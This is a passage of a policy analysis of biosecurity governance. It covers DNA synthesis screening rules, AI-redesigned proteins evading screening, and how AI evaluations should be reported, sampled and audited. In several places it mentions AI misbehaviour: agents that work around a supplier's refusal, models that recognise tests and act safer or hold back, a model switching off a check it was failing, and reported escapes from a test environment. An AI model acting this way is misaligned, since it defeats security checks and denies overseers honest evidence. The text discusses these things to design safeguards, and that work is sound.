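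For example, a simplified rule might move new versions of a tool to managed access if an independent test shows that the tool can predict a certain hazardous property as accurately as a laboratory can measure it. Everyone would know the trigger in advance, and tools that didn't meet it would stay open. In 2025, the US National Academies recommended a version with an earlier trigger, in which the government starts watching for an ability once someone collects a certain dataset that could make it possible.

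RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop whose participants strongly supported the approach. It appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous the tools are today, because they only have to agree on what would change their minds.

The "if" condition is hard to measure. The AI 800-1 draft warns that new design abilities are difficult to assess because there may be no baseline for comparison and no safe way to test the results in a laboratory. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have built an index that rates tools by capability, potential for misuse, accessibility and maturity. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the follow-up work. An index like this could supply the measurements needed to judge whether the condition has been met, but someone with legal authority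 would still have to carry out the required response.

Advocates of open science object that restricted tools are hard to check. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without its code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest because others could not test or build on the results. DeepMind had withheld the code largely for commercial reasons, but the objection applies equally to restrictions for safety. The company released the code in November 2024 and now offers managed access to the weights, giving them to academics on request but not to commercial users.

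A second objection is that the restrictions mainly burden defenders. People who develop vaccines and track outbreaks need good predictions about viruses, and they far outnumber attackers. Small tools are also easy to reproduce, so a rule in one country may move the work to another. These are good arguments against broad restrictions, such as a ban on training with any viral data. They are weaker against a narrow trigger that covers a handful of tools, if vetted researchers get access quickly and the standard requires developers to publish how many applications they refuse.

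## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design has to be made into physical material before anyone can use it, and most laboratories buy that material from companies that make DNA to order. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before filling the orders. The check doesn't depend on knowing whether an AI model was involved, so it can still work if every AI safeguard has failed.

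An order for synthetic DNA also provides better evidence than a conversation with an AI model. The order shows both what someone wants and who wants it, as IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out, while an AI developer often knows neither for certain.

### What a supplier checks

Screening of DNA orders predates modern AI. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London. Many suppliers did not screen orders at the time. Three years later five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common screening protocol (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Later rules mostly follow the outline of that protocol.

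Software first compares the ordered sequence, and the protein it would encode, with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with general databases of known sequences. Under US guidance from 2010, an order needed a closer look if part of it matched a regulated organism better than anything else. This "best match" rule limits false alarms, because harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with dangerous relatives.

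The supplier then checks the customer. It collects the customer's institution, address and contact details, and compares names with government lists of prohibited buyers. If the sequence is controlled, the supplier verifies the customer independently and asks about the intended use. A human expert reviews flagged orders and accepts them, rejects them, or accepts them subject to more customer checks. The 2010 guidance advises suppliers to contact the FBI about concerns they cannot resolve. It also advises them to keep records for eight years, because US prosecutors have that long to bring a case for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

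Expert review is the most expensive part of screening, and it becomes harder for suppliers to afford as the price of DNA falls. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed replacing it with an automatic check against a preselected list, which they would keep updating. Critics considered this weaker than what many firms already did, and Epstein and colleagues report that the proponents had withdrawn it by September. Free software has since reduced the cost of the first step, comparing orders with a database. SecureDNA, which began at MIT in 2019, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so customers keep their designs secret and nobody can read the dangerous sequences in the database.

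### ISO 20688-2

The international standard for this industry, ISO 20688-2, is mainly about manufacturing quality, and no country has to adopt it. It was published in March 2024 and covers the production and quality control of double-stranded DNA. ISO (2024) lists biosafety and biosecurity alongside subjects such as quality management and product specifications, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* calls the standard the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening orders.

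ISO 20688-2 sets fairly basic requirements for screening. According to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, it and its companion for shorter sequences, ISO 20688-1, require a supplier to set up a sequence screening mechanism, but gaps in the definitions in existing standards and guidelines lead to uneven practice. Two suppliers could therefore both conform while one catches far fewer dangerous sequences than the other. An auditor can confirm that a supplier has a mechanism without establishing that it works.

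A third part of the standard, ISO 20688-3, may fill some of the gaps. ISO (2026) registered it as a preliminary item in June, under the title "Screening requirements for ensuring biosafety and biosecurity". The title refers to requirements, but the scope describes "recommended approaches and implementation considerations". If the final text contains only recommendations, no supplier can be found non-compliant. Countries have not yet voted on the project, so there is still time to decide whether it will set requirements.

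### The American framework and its replacement

In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework under which federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from suppliers that screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes its two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) against lists of controlled agents. From 13 October 2026, the minimum length would drop to 50, and suppliers would also look for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

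Nine days after the first stage was due to start, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed with no new text, and according to Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, nobody could be sure of the old framework's status. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

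The biggest change under the new policy is that someone other than the supplier checks the screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. NIST will now write the screening standards and verify the "screeners" that apply them, while the Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of "Adherent Suppliers". To be listed, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

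NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them, and will red-team both screeners and suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The U.S. policy combines a requirement to screen with an outside test of whether the screening works, a combination that ISO 20688-2 seems to lack.

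The penalties apply to recipients of federal funding. After a violation, a researcher can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution. According to NTI, compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

### Which duties bind anyone today

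The buying rule in NSTM-6 does not yet apply. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, with full effect in October 2027, so the 50-nucleotide minimum will start about a year later than planned in the 2024 framework.

The older American laws already in force restrict particular materials, but they don't require suppliers to screen what they sell. Anyone who possesses the genomes of certain dangerous viruses, or genes for certain toxins, needs government authorisation. A 2004 law makes it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without permission, and export rules cover some genetic material.

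The British government published screening guidance for both suppliers and users in October 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the guidance as comprehensive but voluntary, with nothing comparable to the American threat of lost funding. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to be adopted in 2027.

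| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US laws on dangerous agents, smallpox and exports | Binding | People who hold, make or export the controlled material |
| US national policy, NSTM-6 | Issued; full force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | The wider commercial market |
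| UK guidance | Voluntary | Suppliers and users |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| ISO 20688-2 | Voluntary | Makers of double-stranded DNA |

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the first of the two American bills, S. 3741 (the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act), in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The second, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, with binding rules from the Department of Commerce within a year and a review every two years.

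The bills have unusual support. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA signed an open letter for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies also have commercial reasons to support a mandate, because firms that pay for screening compete with firms that don't. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* openly presents a mandate as protection for domestic industry. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily. These commercial concerns do not refute the security case for screening, and free or shared screening services would reduce the danger of entrenchment.

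### AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software mostly works by checking how closely an order resembles known proteins of concern, and AI design tools can produce versions that resemble them less. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, found that existing screening tools could not reliably recognise some proteins of concern after AI software had redesigned them. They did all of the work on computers.

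Before publishing, the researchers told the makers of screening tools about the flaw, as security researchers do with software, and the makers updated their products. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the designs that a computer predicted were most likely to keep their original function. That is a large improvement on a serious gap, but some of those designs still got through, and nobody tested the predictions in a laboratory. The figure also reflects the design tools of the time, so it would be a mistake to write it into a standard as a lasting property of the screening software. NTI sensibly wants NIST's tests to include AI-designed sequences.

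A longer-term answer is to screen sequences by what they would do instead of what they look like. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (2026), Able, Alexanian and colleagues, several of whom contributed to the *Science* study, propose gradually adding predictions of function to screening as the models improve. They acknowledge that the field still lacks standard definitions of "functions of concern", ways to evaluate such screening, and enough experiments on hazardous functions. Developing the definitions and evaluation methods is ordinary work for a standards body.

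Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving viral data out of a biological AI model's training makes it worse at predicting what viral proteins do. Screeners need to make such predictions, so if developers widely adopt this filtering, screeners will probably need vetted access to unfiltered models.

### Tiered access to the study's data

Wittmann and colleagues could not publish everything without helping the people that screening is meant to stop, but other researchers need to check the result and tool makers need examples to test against. They divided the data and code into tiers by potential hazard and published the general findings openly. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that also offers free screening software, controls access to the rest. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are and what they want the material for, and those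 it approves sign a use agreement that fits the tier. The arrangement allows material to be released if it stops being sensitive, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

*Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. A standards body could copy most of it by publishing the test design and scoring method and leaving the test sequences with a custodian. NIST will face the same problem with its list of sequences of concern, because suppliers need to apply the list but an attacker would want to read it. SecureDNA's encrypted comparison shows that a screener can sometimes use a list without seeing it.

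The arrangement puts a lot of trust in IBBIS as the custodian. If IBBIS refused access to a critic of the study, or approved someone careless, outsiders would have trouble finding out. A formal standard would need the same rules on deadlines, appeals and published refusals as vetted access to AI models. It would also need funding for as long as the data stay dangerous, which could be much longer than a typical grant lasts.

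### Suppliers outside the system

NSTM-6 covers a large part of the American market but perhaps only a quarter of the world's. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of world purchases at 30 to 40 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a global share of 23 to 30 per cent. This is a rough estimate because the first figure counts customers rather than the size of their orders, and drug companies are among the biggest buyers.

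The indirect effect should be larger, because a supplier that screens for federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen for everyone. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. An attacker would look for suppliers that sell only to private customers, because they have little reason to screen.

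In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose measurable targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to the suppliers that screen, about 28 per cent of all suppliers would still miss a dangerous order. The third target is therefore that an attacker shouldn't easily be able to tell which suppliers are weak.

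That target partly conflicts with a public list of approved suppliers. Honest researchers need the list to obey the rule, but people trying to avoid screening can also use it to see which suppliers are missing. The problem would shrink if the law covered everyone, since a supplier missing from the list would then be breaking the law and regulators could act. This seems a stronger argument for the pending bills than protecting American industry.

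### Machines, lists and states

Benchtop synthesisers print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The 2024 framework would have asked manufacturers to build screening into new machines from October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under NSTM-6, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though the rule allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. The rule applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing an article in *Science*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is concerned about the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to.

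Suppliers also screen against different lists of agents. The 2010 American guidance concentrated on agents that were already under legal control, partly because scientists could not then tell from a sequence alone whether it was dangerous. The IGSC's database adds agents from other countries' lists. A sequence that one supplier flags may therefore pass at another, even if both are careful. A single NIST list would fix this for suppliers in the American system, but an omission from that list would be more harmful because all of those suppliers would miss the same agent.

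The 50-nucleotide minimum is a similar compromise. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but told *Science* that the minimum leaves a gap. Checking shorter sequences produces more false matches, because a short stretch of DNA is more likely to also appear in harmless organisms. A supplier also cannot see what a customer has bought from others. In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed a national clearinghouse to look for related orders. NSTM-6 partly does this by having screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, but records of unflagged orders stay with the supplier.

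Screening does very little against a government programme, because a state can make its own DNA and may already hold dangerous organisms. Gronvall also notes that scientists can modify organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. These are reasons to treat screening as one layer among several. It is most useful against individuals and small groups who have to buy what they need, the same people described in the lower capability thresholds for AI models.

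Funding may be the most immediate limit. NIST's duties depend on available funds, and Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time with no certainty of being paid for it. If NIST verifies the screeners late, suppliers cannot qualify on time, and the government will have to either delay the rule or cut off researchers' supply of synthetic DNA.

### What AI standards could add

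AI agents can already use websites, fill in forms and pay for things, so some will order DNA for legitimate laboratories. A standard for AI agents could require that they buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from suppliers that screen orders. In the United States, the public list of Adherent Suppliers would make this requirement easy to program and audit. It would also apply to privately funded laboratories, which NSTM-6 does not cover.

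Whichever supplier is used, an AI agent ordering synthetic DNA should identify itself as software and name the person responsible, because customer checks assume that a person or institution answers for the order. The supplier should verify the named person. The agent should not guess when asked about the intended use. A model that fills a blank field with a plausible laboratory address or research purpose has hallucinated in the ordinary sense, but here the false statement would defeat a security check, and the researcher might never know about it.

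If a supplier refuses an order, an agent might try the next supplier even when nobody intends harm, because developers train agents to work around obstacles. A standard should also require the agent to stop after a refusal, tell the responsible person and keep a record. The developer or deployer could hold that record for eight years, the same period for which the supplier keeps its own. A tester can check this safely by giving an agent a mock supplier that rejects a harmless order and watching what the agent does next.

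Such a rule would mostly prevent careless or overeager agents from weakening a check that works reasonably well when humans place the orders. It would not stop someone running an unrestricted open model, who could place the order by hand anyway. Large developers in California could adopt the rule without waiting for a standards body by writing it into the frontier AI frameworks that SB 53 requires, and the state could then penalise them for breaking it.

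## Reporting, statistics and audits that serve all three risks

Tests are needed to apply a limit on wrong citations, a biological capability threshold, or a rule that an AI agent must stop when a DNA supplier refuses its order. Most people who rely on a test will not have run it, so they need a report of what the tester did. One format can serve all three risks because readers need much the same information each time.

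### What a test report has to state

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods testers used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The list does not explicitly mention the number of trials or the scoring rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, includes both in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

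A test report should name the model's host, version and settings, and state whether its safeguards were on. The model's name alone is not enough to identify the system, because several companies may host the same model, and one of them may limit how much text it can process or compress it to save money. A buyer who uses a different host from the tester may therefore get a worse product than the one tested.

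According to the International Network, a hosted model's answers can vary even when its settings are fixed and its temperature is zero, which should remove chance from the choice of words. One cause is the way the host groups requests on its servers. A laboratory that tests a hosted model therefore can't rely on the fixed random seeds that Bisconti and Galisai proposed for a stable baseline. It has to run each question several times and report the number of runs.

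Evaluators draw out a model's abilities, a step called elicitation, by adjusting things like the instructions and reasoning time until the model performs at the level the test is supposed to measure. Testers who skip this step may conclude that a model can't do a task when it failed only because of how the instructions were worded. But if they adjust the instructions on the same questions they use for the final score, that score will probably be too high. The network's guidance treats this as one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests experimenting on two to five questions, using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. A tester with a very large set can use a smaller share for adjustments.

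The right amount of elicitation depends on the risk. A hallucination test should measure what an ordinary customer gets, while a biological misuse test should measure how much a capable attacker could extract. The entries in this table are illustrative.

| What the report states | Hallucination | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System and tools | The finished product, with the sources it searches | The model without safeguards, then the product with them | The agent, with the permissions it will have in use |
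| Elicitation | Ordinary questions at default settings | The best attempt by experts with an attacker's likely tools | Ordinary tasks, plus situations where breaking a rule would help the agent finish |
| Trials | Many different questions | Fewer, longer tasks, each repeated | Many runs of each situation |
| Scoring | Right, wrong, abstained and refused, counted separately | A grading scheme and a human baseline | The worst run as well as the average |
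| Checks | Experts re-mark a sample of answers | Signs of refusal or unusually weak effort | Signs that the model recognised the test |

An average score can hide faults in the test. For example, a model may have found the answers online or switched off a check it was failing. The network therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts and keep full logs of both the tested model and any model that scored it. For agents, the report should also describe how the testers isolated the system. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

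### The guidance so far

Most of the documents that could standardise this reporting are still drafts. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Document | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft of January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmarks | Published in February 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment for one organisation's needs | Draft of August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
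| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft of November 2026; comments close on 22 February 2027 |
| NIST "zero draft" on testing | General framework for a future ISO/IEC standard | Outline only, as of July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red-teaming of language models | In development |
| International Network guidance | Automated tests by outside evaluators | Published in July 2026 |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2 as preliminary practices for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and in July the international guidance still linked to the January draft.

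That guidance adds detail on elicitation but has a narrower scope. It leaves out uplift studies, red-teaming, expert assessments and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the agent-specific detail. Automated benchmarks are the main way to measure hallucination, but only a first step for biological misuse. For loss of control, what a model tends to do matters at least as much as what it can do. The most mature guidance therefore suits hallucination best. NIST's draft on uplift should fill part of the gap for biology.

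ISO/IEC 42119-8 would cover benchmarking and red-teaming in one international document. Combining them makes sense because a benchmark estimates how often a model fails on typical requests, while a red team tests whether someone can make it fail. The document's editor, James Gealy, leads standards work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks (Z/Yen, *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*, 2026).

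The outline in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is more general and would not prescribe particular methods. It mainly contributes definitions. Evaluation is the broad term for judging a system against documented criteria, and testing is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. A legal research assistant could pass verification by giving no more than 2 wrong citations per 100 questions, as specified, but fail validation at a firm that works mainly with unpublished decisions.

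By these definitions, scoring a model on virology questions is testing, but judging whether the score means an attack is more likely is not, because nobody can reduce that judgement to a repeatable procedure. The outline acknowledges that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria, that results are valid only for a limited time, and that many findings about AI will be probabilities.

NIST plans to give the finished draft to INCITS, whose AI committee represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If the subcommittee takes it up, NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. NIST's project page listed only the outline at the end of July 2026, more than ten months after the comment deadline. A full companion draft on documentation was already out for comment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a separate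 four-stage method that an organisation can use to build its own assessment. A customised assessment is more relevant to its user but harder to compare with anyone else's.

In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) said that general-purpose models need separate guidance. Their possible failures are harder to list in advance than those of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which has a narrow range of inputs and outputs. The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish models from finished systems, and to recommend comparing a model with other tools an attacker could use. For biological tests, it wants evaluators to consult scientists with advanced degrees and laboratory experience.

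These requests are sensible, and distinguishing models from systems would prevent many misleading comparisons. The Forum also recommended that the guidance draw on the Forum's own technical reports, which describe practices its members helped to develop. The reports are a natural starting point because few others have tested such models, but a standard that simply copied them would give members little reason to change their practices.

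### How much a sample can certify

If a model gives wrong answers to 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its measured error rate is 10 per cent. The true rate on questions of that kind could be somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95 per cent margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of questions. For a measured rate of 10 per cent on 1,000 questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the range is roughly 8 to 12 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

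This formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Evaluators can instead find the highest failure rate that would leave at least a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If trials are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3 ÷ n, so 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent.

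| Independent trials | 95% margin if the measured rate is 10% | Upper limit if there are no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ±1.1 points | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 0.03% |

A perfect score on 3,000 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million requests a day.

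A standard that sets an error limit has to specify how to treat the margin of error. If the limit is 10 per cent and applies to the measured rate, a product with a true rate of 11 per cent would pass a test of 1,000 questions by luck about one time in six. If its developer ran the test four times, with new questions each time, and reported only the best result, the product would have a slightly better than even chance of passing. The standard could require the measured rate plus the margin of error to be below the limit, and it should require developers to report every attempt.

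The trials also have to be independent. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but if the model always answers a given question the same way, the effective sample size is 300. The upper limit after a perfect score would then be 1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. Setting questions aside for elicitation also reduces the sample. If a tester has 1,000 questions and keeps 250 for the final score, the margin around a 10 per cent error rate doubles to about 3.7 points.

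NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse in test reports. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions, and its margin of error is wider because the test contains only some of them. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without good evidence that they differ in generalised accuracy. A buyer's staff will ask their own questions, so a standard for products should normally use generalised accuracy.

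NIST also demonstrates a statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. On data from 22 models, it produced narrower margins of error than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It can also separate consistent errors from erratic ones. The models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning tasks. In one set, they tended to get a given question right or wrong every time, while in the other their answers to the same question varied more. This distinction would help a developer predict whether comparing several answers from one model, as semantic entropy does, would catch its hallucinations.

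### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

The upper limit of 0.1 per cent applies to requests that resemble those in the test, and an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Suppose one in 100,000 of all the ways to ask for dangerous help gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 3,000 at random has a 97 per cent chance of seeing no failure. An attacker can keep trying, learn from each refusal and, after one success, reuse or share the method. From then on, the failure rate for that attacker may be close to 100 per cent. Even an attacker who guessed at random would have a 50 per cent chance of success after about 69,000 requests, which software could send if nobody closed the account first.

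A report on safeguards should therefore include how many people tried to defeat them, what expertise and access those people had, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's measure of expert effort describes these attempts better than a failure rate does. But it provides no statistical guarantee, since 100 hours without a success doesn't rule out success in the next hour or by a method the team never considered.

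A model that behaves differently under test causes a separate problem. If an agent breaks its rules in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, it will show no violations in 3,000 trials, or even in three million. Running more trials doesn't help because the calculation assumes that tests and real use come from the same population, which is false in this case.

Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, and the International Network recommends reporting any they find. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, and researchers cannot yet reliably measure that. In a test for loss of control, an agent that recognises the test will probably look safer than it is. In a biological test, a model that holds back would look less capable than it is. The results of a hallucination test could be too favourable if the model is more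 careful with questions that look like an exam.

More realistic tests help, and so does checking a sample of real work after release. Sampling is fairly easy for hallucination because there are plenty of real answers. Developers can also review the logs of agents at work. There is no such sample for biological misuse, so a certificate for a biological safeguard should state what the testers tried and when the certificate expires, without converting the result into a probability of attack.

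### Who tests, who accredits and who pays

A developer can assess its own product, a customer can assess it before buying, or both can rely on an independent laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that testing during development has a different goal from conformity assessment, even if the methods overlap. Developers test to find and fix faults, while an assessor decides whether the finished product meets the standard. The assessor's result means little if the developer has already adjusted the product to the assessor's questions.

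An accreditation body checks the laboratory's staff qualifications, its procedures and any conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 17025 sets the general requirements for testing laboratories in every field, and NIST already runs an accreditation programme for laboratories. ISO/IEC 42006 sets similar requirements for auditors of AI management systems, but those auditors may not be able to judge a test of virology skills.

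Accreditation bodies in other fields often send laboratories a sample with known properties and compare their results. Accreditors could do the same for AI by giving each laboratory a model with planted faults, such as a set of false facts or a weakened filter, and recording how many faults the laboratory finds. Accreditation should also be specific to the risk, because a laboratory that is good at measuring false citations may have no biologists and nowhere secure to keep hazardous answers.

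The developer usually pays the laboratory that assesses it, which gives the laboratory a reason to please the developer. Accreditation reduces this problem, since a laboratory that passes everyone may lose its status, but the developer can still choose the most lenient of several accredited laboratories.

### Auditing a secret test

A biological test can be audited while its questions stay secret, provided that the procedure is public. The tester can publish the test's purpose, number of tasks, human baseline, scoring method and threshold. An auditor with security clearance and training in biology then inspects the rest.

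Before the test, the tester could give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and scoring software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The auditor can later confirm that the tester did not drop awkward questions after seeing the results. Re-marking a random sample of answers would check the scoring. If 300 re-marked answers show no marking error, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. The auditor could also ask the tester to run the test on older models with known abilities, to see whether their scores are in a plausible order.

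These checks can confirm that the tester followed the procedure, but not that the tasks are a good stand-in for the skills an attacker needs. A second team with its own questions would test that better than any inspection of the first team's work. The logs also need protection because they may contain hazardous answers. A custodian could hold them, as IBBIS does for the data on redesigned proteins.

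NIST's AITE programme is a partial model for confidential tests. PYMNTS describes it as testing AI models on data that their developers have not seen. Its first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to CDO Magazine, so it is not a biosecurity test. But owners of confidential datasets can submit them and get detailed results for leading models. An institute with secret biological questions needs a similar service, and would also have to keep the questions off developers' servers.

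An audit is impossible if the procedure is secret. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Companies could cooperate with such tests, but outsiders could not judge what a pass meant.

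### Reusing evidence between companies

The company that builds a model is often not the one that sells the finished product, and assessing everything again at each stage is expensive. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, has set up the Appia Foundation to write modular specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Creates the Appia Foundation to Establish Standardized Specifications* calls the basis of Appia's design "evidence pass-through". Each organisation assesses only the parts relevant to its role. If a model developer had shown that it met the relevant modules, the maker of a legal research assistant could use that evidence and test only its own search system and interface.

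This could save much duplicate work in areas such as security and record-keeping. It is less suited to hallucination, because the rate of false answers depends on how the model, the sources and the instructions work together. The NIST outline warns that AI systems are hard to divide into parts that evaluators can assess separately, and that a component may behave differently in its final setting. The maker of the research assistant would still have to test the whole product.

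For biological misuse, evidence about the model's underlying ability should remain useful to companies that later use the model, unless they train it further or add specialised tools. Evidence about safeguards holds only as long as nobody changes or removes them. An Appia module should therefore list the changes that invalidate a result.

Appia's founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard, along with insurers and companies that sell assessments. Nemko Digital, one of the assessment companies, says members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join. Assessors know which requirements they can check in practice, but they also earn money from every requirement that needs an assessor. Nemko Digital describes the criteria as "still taking form", so nobody can yet tell how demanding they will be.

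### A clearinghouse for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees into the system instead of paying auditors directly. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit so that developers could not shop around for a lenient one.

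They compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts, all of which are subject to some outside checking. In one respect their plan goes further than the American rules for public company accounts, which let each company select and pay its own auditors, though an independent board oversees them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh write that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by developers or by assessors that developers select. This is slightly overstated, since the American and British government institutes also test models. But those tests depend on the developer's cooperation, so the argument that testing lacks independence is mostly right.

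The opt-in fee is a weak point because developers that expect a bad audit have the most reason not to opt in, unless customers, insurers or government buyers insist on an audit. Neutral assignment also needs enough qualified firms to choose from. If only two firms can handle biological tests, a developer will have a good idea of which one will audit it, and the same few people may move between auditing and working for developers.

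Political independence is another difficulty. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and want private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight. But the clearinghouse would be federal too, so an administration that wanted a favourable result could pressure it over accreditation or assignments. Such pressure would be easier to notice if the clearinghouse published its assignment rules and its reasons each time it refused accreditation.

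### The White House accord

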